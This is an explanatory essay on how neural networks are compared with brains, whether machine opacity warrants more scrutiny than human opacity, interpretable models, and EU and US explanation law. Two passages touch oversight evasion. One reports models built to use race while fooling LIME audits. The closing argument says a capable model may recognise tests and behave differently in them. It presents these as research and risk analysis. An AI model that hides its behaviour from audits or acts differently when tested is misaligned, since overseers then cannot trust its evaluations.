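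The test has to use new pictures, because a map with thousands of weights can fit almost any set of a few hundred recordings. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the procedure behind Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark. The procedure fits the map on 90% of the pictures, tests it on the other 10%, and repeats this ten times with different pictures held out.

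Biological neurons are also noisy. The same picture produces a somewhat different response each time, and no model could predict that part. Researchers therefore show each picture many times, measure how much of the variation between pictures is repeatable, and divide by it:

brain predictivity = (variance explained on new pictures) / (variance that is not noise)

If the map explains 36% of a neuron's variance and 72% of that variance is repeatable, the score is 50%.

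Studies often report only the network's best-scoring layer. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the best score from many comparisons tends to be high even when the things compared are unrelated, and that deeper networks have more layers to choose from.

### The evidence from monkey vision

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared networks with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area late in the visual pathway that helps to identify objects. Among the many networks they tried, those that were better at naming objects also tended to predict IT responses better. Their best network explained 48.5% of the variance that was not noise, about twice as much as earlier models. Its weights came from learning to recognise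 objects, and the researchers used the brain recordings only to fit a linear map from the network's units to the neural responses.

The order of the layers also matches the visual pathway to some extent. In one network that *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* examines, earlier layers better predicted V4, an intermediate visual area, and later layers better predicted IT. The best layer for IT had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 with the recordings, or about 77% of the variance.

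It may be unreasonable to expect a perfect score from a model, because even another monkey's brain would not achieve one. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose judging a model by whether it differs from a brain more than one brain differs from another. For example, if one monkey's neurons explained 60% of the variance in another's, a model that explained 54% would reach 90% of that standard. They report that the best models reach about 90% on common IT benchmarks but are far below that for part of the monkey's frontal cortex, and that there is also a clear gap for human hearing.

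### Language models and simple confounds

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with recordings from the brains of people who were reading or listening to language. GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, matched the recordings most closely. In one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that was not noise. The researchers suggested that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word.

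*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation. A model that learns to predict text has to pick up many general features of language, and those features could help predict brain activity even if the brain isn't trying to predict words.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets and found a more basic problem. The main dataset came from two experiments, in which nine and six people read short passages in a brain scanner, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into a training set and a test set, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Scans taken close together tend to look alike regardless of what the sentences mean. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information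 about language, only about which sentences were near each other in the same passage, and it scored higher than GPT2-XL on the shuffled data.

They then kept each passage entirely in one set. GPT2-XL now explained between 3% and 4% of the total variance, before any correction for noise. Simple features could account for most of this:

| Features included | Share of GPT2-XL's result explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
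|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| The same, plus the sense in which each word is used | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Even GPT2-XL with random weights had scored surprisingly well in earlier work, which led some researchers to suggest that the transformer design is naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the untrained model's result in one experiment and all of it in the other. In the second dataset, recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence explained about 82% of the trained model's result. In the third dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

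These findings undermine the claim of a 100% match, but language models and brains still have something in common, since word meanings matter to both. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reached the conclusion in its title by giving a model altered versions of the sentences that people had read. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also found that information about position was key to high scores, but its comparison with transformers trained on other kinds of data suggests that exposure to human language contributes too.

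Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study datasets with many more recordings per person, where complex features might add more. Some later evidence for resemblance concerns timing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tested whether the order of a model's layers matches the order in which brain activity unfolds after a word. The match was closer in larger models and those given more context. Models with a closer match also tended to predict brain activity better (a correlation of 0.54). Sentence length alone would not obviously produce such an order, so this is better evidence than a single score, but it is still correlational.

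### Do capable networks converge?

If networks and brains do resemble each other, the reason may be that any capable system ends up representing the world in much the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main reason is that the more tasks a network has to do well, the fewer representations will work. They expect brains to be part of this trend, because brains also have to extract the structure of the world from images and sounds.

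Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many items were on both lists:

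score = (items on both lists) / 10, averaged over all the pictures

Better language models generally agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

Later work favours a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more pictures. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In the smaller set, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both models pick other vehicles and appear to agree. In the larger set, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

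Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, agreed about as well when the ten nearest neighbours had to be found among millions as when they had to be found among a thousand. This suggests that the fall in agreement between vision and language models isn't simply due to the larger set being a stricter test. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories, but not the finer arrangement within them.

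Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis by mismatching the pictures and captions, so that any remaining similarity had to come from the method. Networks with more units per layer had higher scores even on mismatched data, which could make larger models look as if they were converging. When the researchers corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The same items were still neighbours in different models, and Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge on these neighbour relationships. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours in a set of about a thousand pictures captures only broad categories.

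*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out three testable predictions of the hypothesis for the brain: larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle both images and text should all match brain recordings better. The timing results fit the prediction about size. But a larger model could match the brain better only because it distinguishes more of the broad categories that the brain does, without any deeper similarity.

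### Predicting the network from the brain

If a network works like a brain area, recordings from that area should also predict the activations of the network's units. Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested this in *Reverse Predictivity*, using recordings from macaque IT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026.

A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose a model has four units, and electrodes record two biological neurons, P and Q. Unit 1 behaves exactly like P and unit 2 exactly like Q. Units 3 and 4 respond to background texture, which neither neuron responds to.

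| What researchers predict | What they predict it from | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | the four units | 100% |
| Neuron Q | the four units | 100% |
| Unit 1 | the two neurons | 100% |
| Unit 2 | the two neurons | 100% |
| Unit 3 | the two neurons | 0% |
| Unit 4 | the two neurons | 0% |

Predicting the brain from the model gives a score of 100%, because the linear map can give units 3 and 4 a weight of zero. Predicting the model from the brain gives an average of 50%. Adding a thousand more units like 3 and 4 would leave the usual brain predictivity at 100%.

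Muzellec and Kar's study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds. It also used 300 altered versions, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The best models explained about half of the variance in the monkeys' neural responses, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units poorly. When the researchers used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the predictions were about equally good in both directions.

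*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and tests of 80 people on the same kind of images. Muzellec and Kar call the network units that activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex could predict "common" and the others "unique". The best-predicted tenth of a network's units matched the successes and failures of both people and monkeys better than the worst-predicted tenth did.

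The comparison between monkeys shows that the asymmetry does not always arise when researchers compare two visual systems. It is less useful for ruling out the possibility that some "unique" units match neurons nobody recorded, since electrodes at a few hundred sites sample only a tiny part of IT. Recordings from two monkeys with similar numbers of electrodes would still predict each other about equally well, because both samples would be equally sparse.

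The linear map could also be at fault, because it can make similar networks look different. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. For the middle layers, a linear map from one copy to another worked only moderately well. A map that accounted for the function each unit applies to its weighted sum worked much better.

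Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry through training. They added a penalty that made a vision model's activations vary along fewer directions. The share of the units' variance that IT recordings could explain rose from 12% to as much as 29%. They also report a combined score:

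combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

F is the score for predicting the brain from the model, and R is the score for predicting the model from the brain. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in F as modest, but these figures imply that F fell from somewhere near 60% to about 33%. A model whose activations vary along fewer directions is also easier to predict from 168 recording sites, even if it has not become more like a brain. Training can therefore change the asymmetry, but a smaller asymmetry does not necessarily mean a better match.

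### Images that look the same only to a network

Researchers can also compare what networks and people ignore. In the small network for "exactly one is on", the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so everything from the hidden layer onwards is the same whichever input was on. A person looking at two lights would see which one was on. Different inputs that produce the same activations are called model metamers.

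In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for large vision and hearing networks. They started from noise and used gradient descent to change the input, not the weights, until the activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural picture or sound. If a network ignored the same things as people, its metamer of a dog should have looked like a dog to them. Metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network seems to ignore some things that other networks do not. Changes in training made the metamers more recognisable but did not eliminate the difference between networks and people. Networks that did well on brain benchmarks did not reliably produce recognisable metamers.

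Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, also in 2023, criticised the reliance on brain predictivity and pointed to many psychological experiments in which networks behave unlike people. In a well-known example, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When they named one of the two, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard network about 22%. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like elephants also have elephant skin, so a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. Researchers would discover the difference only with pictures that separate shape from texture.

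Some of these gaps have narrowed. Google researchers reported in 2023 that a vision network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time. Some of the criticism is also in dispute. Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT largely because both respond to the background of a picture. Feather and colleagues reply that IT itself represents more than the category of an object, so a good model of IT should too.

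An experiment on perceived position found a difference between brains and networks that may be harder to fix. After people watch stripes drift to the right for 30 seconds, a stationary object seems to be slightly to the left of its true position. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, measured an average leftward shift of 0.20 degrees of visual angle in people, and a shift of 0.13 degrees to the right after stripes that drifted left. They then trained a linear decoder to read an object's position from activity in macaque IT. The decoded position also shifted opposite to the stripes' motion, although the picture of the object had not changed.

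None of the networks they tested showed this shift, though some encoded position very accurately. Networks that process one picture at a time were almost certain not to show it, because they have no memory of the stripes. The failure of recurrent and video networks, which do carry information from one moment to the next, is more informative. When the researchers applied the change they had measured in IT to a network's activations, the shift appeared. This shows what the networks lack, but not that they would learn it by themselves.

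How well networks predict brain activity also depends on what the animal is doing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* that 38 networks predicted IT less well when monkeys were telling objects apart than when they were just looking at the same pictures. The drop was largest 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, late enough in the response for signals to have returned from other areas. They consider the difference modest and still defend using large datasets from animals that are only looking.

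### Shared information and shared mechanism

Many of the critics are not hostile to the approach. Kohitij Kar, the senior researcher on the reverse predictivity and object position studies, had earlier defended it in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023). The paper calls modified versions of these networks the leading scientific hypotheses about how primates recognise objects. Unlike a verbal theory, such a network makes a precise prediction for any picture, so an experiment can prove it wrong. On this view, metamers and reversed predictions help researchers improve the models.

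That is a good reason to keep using the networks in research. But some very different systems can get high scores. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared vision models and language models with brain activity in four people and six macaques that viewed the same 1,000 captioned pictures. Models trained only on text could predict activity in visual areas, and the pattern was much the same in both species. Macaques have no language, so the result can't mean that their visual system works like a language model. More likely, a caption such as "a dog on a beach" contains some of the information that the monkey's neurons carry about the picture.

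Even the match between layers and brain areas is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks on recordings from four human visual areas. One network had a separate branch for each area and did not learn a hierarchy, yet it still predicted the activity accurately. A network can therefore predict activity in these areas without a series of layers that match them in order.

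The linear map can also predict a brain area's responses from units that behave quite differently from that area. Parts of the human visual cortex respond strongly to faces, bodies or places, and some network units are selective for the same categories. But according to *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, those units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the matching brain areas.

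A high score is therefore evidence that the differences between pictures that affect the recorded neurons also affect the network, in a form that a weighted sum can recover. It does not show that the network works out this information by the same steps as the brain, uses it for the same purpose or learned it in the same way. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, a May 2026 study on Meta's AI site, examined learning more directly. It found that activations in trained networks map reliably onto the order of visual areas, but the gradients that backpropagation computes do not show the same correspondence.

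Thobani and colleagues argue that better comparisons could identify mechanisms as well. They propose using the strictest kind of map that still relates one animal's brain to another's, and applying it in both directions between a model and a brain. In mice and people, such maps predicted activity well and still distinguished one brain area from another, so a map can predict accurately and also tell mechanisms apart. Interventions can add stronger evidence. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes using a network to design a picture that should strongly activate a chosen biological neuron, then showing the picture to the animal. Success would show that the network has captured what drives the neuron, but not how the brain computes the neuron's response.

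A match with the brain doesn't make a network less opaque, because neuroscientists can't fully explain the matching neurons either. A smaller model can make both easier to explain. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes how researchers trained a large model on recordings from macaques, then shrank it to about a thousandth of its size. The small version predicted the neurons' activity better than any large-scale system, and it was simple enough for the researchers to identify a group of neurons that detects dots.

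## If human brains are opaque too, why ask more of machines?

Neuroscientists cannot fully explain the human brain, yet patients let surgeons operate on them and most defendants accept a judge's ruling. People who defend the use of opaque AI often turn this into an argument:

1. We trust doctors and judges, although nobody can read their brains.
2. Opacity is therefore no bar to trust.
3. Anyone who demands that machines be transparent is holding them to a double standard.

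People often misreport the causes of their choices, as the shoppers with the stockings did, so a common contrast between people and machines gives people too much credit. Legge (2026), for example, introducing a Stanford business school video on the "black box problem", writes that human problem-solvers can articulate their reasoning, while AI systems may be difficult to interpret. Whether machines deserve as much trust as people also depends on how much anyone could learn by looking inside them, and on why people trust each other.

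### Full access to a network and to a brain

Researchers can pause, copy and edit a trained network in ways that are impossible with a brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison, though it calls the study of networks from the inside "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many intriguing results but little agreement on how they fit together.

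In 1986, John White and colleagues published a connectome, or wiring map, of the 302 biological neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They traced the connections by hand through images of very thin slices. Henry remarks that people still argue about what this wiring does and why.

Part of the reason is that the map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly, or whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell. It also omits chemical signals that spread without passing through synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured more than 23,000 pairs of cells, and the signals often did not travel as expected from the map. A developer knows the exact value and sign of every weight in a network. Biologists never had such complete information about the worm, so it is a weaker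 precedent than it seems.

In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a similar map to build an artificial network with the wiring of the cells that help a fly see motion. They didn't know how strong the connections were, so they set the strengths by training the network to detect motion. The trained units behaved much like the corresponding cells had in many earlier experiments. The researchers could predict a lot from the wiring once they added a good guess about what the circuit was for.

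A 2025 project called MICrONS mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neuroscientists have learned from the data which kinds of cell tend to connect, but nobody can yet use the data to explain how the mouse recognises what it sees.

Even with complete information about a system, a researcher might use methods that miss how it works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in 2017 on a system that people fully understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. The chip dates from 1975 and ran early home computers and game consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

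In one experiment they removed a single transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all the games. The other 385 each affected only one or two games. These transistors help with simple operations, such as adding two bits, that one game needed and another did not. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have wrongly concluded that it had "Donkey Kong transistors".

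Interpretability researchers also switch off parts of a network to see what breaks, so they could make the same mistake. But the chip's engineers can explain it well in terms of adders and registers, so an explanation existed and the methods failed to find it. Some experiments on language models are also more informative than removing parts. For example, when researchers swapped Haiku's Texas features for California ones, they learned something about what those features represent, as well as that the answer depended on them.

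*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what would count as understanding an artificial network when researchers know its wiring, its activity and everything it was trained on. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) answer that understanding requires a compact description, which a trained network may not have. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. A system that knows as much as a person about objects must also contain many separate facts that no simpler principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

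Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that neuroscientists will find a concept that summarizes the brain the way temperature summarizes a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and the effects of their past soon disappear, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by experience since birth. They therefore recommend understanding a network through its architecture, objective, learning rule and data. The first three can be described in a few pages.

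They may be right that the facts inside a network can't be compressed, but there could still be a short account of how the network uses them. Nobody can reduce a telephone directory to a few rules, yet anyone who knows alphabetical order can explain how to look up a number. The two-step route from Dallas to Austin was similarly short, although the facts it used were arbitrary. Developers also already know a network's architecture, objective and data. That knowledge helps an engineer build a better model, but someone whose loan application a bank has refused wants to know about one decision.

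Lillicrap and Kording have no doubt that a network is far easier to understand than a brain. If the same effort produces much more insight into a network, it isn't obviously unfair to ask more of machines than of brains.

### What trust in people rests on

People trust others without being able to inspect their brains, as patients do with surgeons. They have other grounds for that trust, and only some of those grounds apply to a model.

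One reason to ask more of machines is that people are built alike. A patient can guess how a tired doctor will go wrong, and a doctor who can explain how to treat a feverish child can almost certainly recognise a child. Licensing exams depend on this similarity. Examiners ask a few hundred questions and infer how the candidate will handle thousands of situations that the exam doesn't cover. The same inference is riskier for a model. One image network did well on ordinary photographs but mistook a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant, which a person with the same score would not have done. Training on human text gives a language model some human habits, but the model is still built differently from a person, however much it is tested.

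A model can build up a much longer track record than any doctor. If a system has made no serious errors in n independent cases, the true error rate p is probably low, because a high one would have produced an error by now. The usual 95% limit comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A doctor with 3,000 cases and no serious error has a serious error rate below about 0.1%. For a model with three million cases and no serious error, the limit is about 0.0001%. But these limits hold only if future cases resemble past ones and the system stays the same. Developers often replace their models, and the count of cases has to start again with each new set of weights.

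Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain condition in 5% of the patients who have it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in 0.25% of those patients. Two copies of a model that misses it as often as each doctor might both miss it in nearly 5%, so a second opinion would help very little.

People can also question each other. A patient can ask why a doctor rejected another treatment, and a lawyer can cross-examine a witness. The answers may be poor evidence of what went on in the brain, but they can still make later decisions more consistent. A doctor who tells a patient that she won't prescribe a drug because of his kidney disease will feel some pressure to treat the next such patient the same way. A reason that a model gives in one conversation has no such effect on the next, unless a developer arranges it. On the other hand, a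 bank can rerun a model on the same application with only the name changed, which is a better test for prejudice than questioning a loan officer.

Finally, doctors can lose their licence and be sued, and higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling. A model can't be penalised, but the law can hold its developer or user liable for its mistakes. In practice, often neither is held responsible. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the data scientist may not have foreseen how the model would be used, the company using it may not understand it, and the person affected may not know that a model was involved.

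Opacity alone therefore doesn't rule out trust, but demanding transparency from machines isn't necessarily a double standard. The same standard, enough evidence of reliability, can require different things of a doctor with a long career and a model released last month. When there are fewer other grounds for trusting a model, we need to understand more about how it works.

### Accuracy before explanation

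Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they still don't know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that accuracy should come before explanation when medical knowledge is incomplete. Evidence that a treatment or diagnostic system works can matter more than a theory of why it works.

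A theory that makes sense can also lead to deadly treatments. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. That explanation was a worse guide than a large trial, which later found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

This is a strong argument against rejecting a system merely because no one can explain it. But accuracy can mislead, as a 1990s study of pneumonia shows. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network made the best predictions, but the team decided against using it. A readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the network might have learned the same thing. Patients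 with asthma had done well because hospitals treated them more aggressively. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with another readable model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 15% without it, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on past records of asthmatic patients who received intensive care will correctly predict a 5% risk for them, and testing it on more past records will confirm this. If a hospital then uses the model to choose whom to send home, it will pick the asthmatic patients first, and 15% of them will die.

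A trial in which the model influenced real decisions could have exposed the problem, and London's argument calls for such evidence. But patients might have died in the trial, while reading the model put nobody at risk. Trials also suit drugs better than software, because aspirin is the same molecule every year but an updated model may need a new trial.

### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue in detail against holding machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. They describe the brain as largely a black box, and argue that decisions about loans and parole involve a lot of intuition. One researcher they quote says that human credit checkers decide largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords called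 it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, a standard that loan officers aren't held to. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep networks.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want explanations like those people give each other. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations of behaviour by physical makeup, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, listing the states of billions of her neurons would not explain her choice better. A good everyday explanation is short and picks out the factor that made the difference. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball similarly doubts that regulations requiring perfect explainability from neural networks will "age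 well".

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is sometimes justified. Their main example is a Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's stability software had pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would be accurate, but it would not help with prevention.

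Human behaviour can also need this kind of explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention people who swear involuntarily because of a neurological disorder, rather than because of any belief or desire. But neuroscientists can seldom trace a decision to the brain's wiring, and they can't easily change the wiring. Engineers can change a program, which makes them more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should be held to higher standards by default, with exceptions such as cases where the higher standard would block an important breakthrough. They also mention that people may have a right to privacy that machines lack.

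They also argue that we may not always be able to explain a model's behavior by its beliefs. For Dennett, we can say that a system believes something only if this helps us predict what it does. Suppose a model refuses a loan, apparently because it "believes" that the applicant is a poor risk, but approves it when she types her address in capital letters. The supposed belief would then be little help in predicting the model's next decision.

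The Boeing software was ordinary code that engineers could read. The crash therefore shows why explanations by design matter, but it doesn't show that anyone can get them from a deep network, where training sets most of what determines the answer. Partial explanations are sometimes possible. For example, examining Claude's internals helped researchers trace its stray Russian answers to faulty training data.

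Much of the disagreement is about who needs the explanation. As Zerilli and colleagues say, an applicant can do more with two sentences about income than with a diagram of a circuit, but an investigator needs the design, as Günther and Kasirzadeh say. The two sentences also have to be true, and if the model is opaque, the applicant may depend on an investigator to check them.

### Models that people can read

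Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers often don't need an opaque model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues against building an opaque model and then fitting a simpler one to explain it. The simpler model can't match the original exactly, or there would be no need for the original. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision doesn't know which group their case is in.

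Explanations of this kind can also be rigged. LIME alters an input many times and fits a formula to the model's results, but some of the altered inputs don't resemble real people's data. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that used race to classify real people but not to classify inputs they detected as artificial. An auditor relying on LIME could have concluded that the models ignored race.

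Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and the company keeps its formula secret. A program that searches for short lists of rules found this one for predicting an arrest within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest
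- otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

On data from one county in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and both were wrong about a third of the time. But a defendant can check whether a court has applied the rules correctly. He can also see that they penalise him for being young and male, and object to that, whereas COMPAS's formula is hidden from him.

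This is good evidence about the kind of data Rudin had in mind, tables whose columns each have a clear meaning, such as age or number of offences. Her group has also built image models that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples. For language, nobody has built a readable model that can do what current chatbots do. OpenAI's sparse transformers come closest, but they take a lot of compute to train, and researchers have explained how they work only on simple tasks.

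Rudin's argument still applies to some uses of language models, because an institution doesn't have to let the model make the final decision. A bank could use a language model to extract an applicant's income and debts from documents, then put those figures into a short scoring formula. An employee can check the figures against the documents, and anyone can check the formula. Rudin would require anyone who wants to use an opaque model to show that a readable one would do worse. That rule seems fair for credit or parole decisions, but it gives little protection for general-purpose chatbots because the requirement is easy to meet.

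### What the law requires when a machine decides

The EU's AI Act deals with explanation mainly in two articles. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) distinguishes them by whom they serve. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank or an employer, to interpret its output. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

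As of December 2026, neither article does much for most people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk also start in December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that in practice the right will apply from that later date. Even then, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

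People in the EU can already use an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively, even when another company calculated the score. In February 2025 the court ruled that an Austrian customer, whom a phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The company that ran the check did not have to hand over its algorithm, but it could not use trade secrecy to withhold everything.

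The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by rerunning the model with altered inputs, without understanding its weights, so the ruling does not exclude opaque models. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.

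The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had one for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules under it require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender could not avoid this duty by saying its model was too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the statutory duty remains. A Colorado law that requires explanations of consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

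Finding the reason for a refusal can be hard even when anyone can read the model. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have both a low income and high debts, and accepts everyone else. A refused applicant could have got the loan with a higher income or with smaller debts, so neither factor is the main reason. SHAP, a popular explanation method, considers the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of adding each one:

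| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of high debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debts | 0 | 1 |
| Debts first, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here 1 means that adding the factor turned an acceptance into a refusal. SHAP attributes the refusal equally to the factors, which is reasonable, but a lender that named only income in its letter would not be lying.

Even the true reason for a decision may be a bad one. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should require AI decisions to be justifiable, because an explanation of the algorithm leaves out the decision's social context. A bank could correctly tell an applicant that her postcode lowered her score, and she could still object that her postcode is not a good reason to refuse her a loan.

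## Does opacity justify caution about advanced AI?

An applicant who loses a loan for a bad reason can complain, and the bank can correct its decision. Some researchers worry about AI systems whose mistakes might be too large to correct. They argue that developers should be more cautious with such systems because nobody fully understands them. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Developers cannot say what goals or habits training has given a model.
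2. Tests cover only some of the situations that the model will meet in use.
3. A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.
4. If a model has a dangerous habit that the tests missed, the harm could be severe.
5. Developers should therefore slow down, restrict how people use the model, or understand it better before they go further.

A "goal" here is a result that a model's actions tend to bring about in many circumstances, whether or not the model wants anything.

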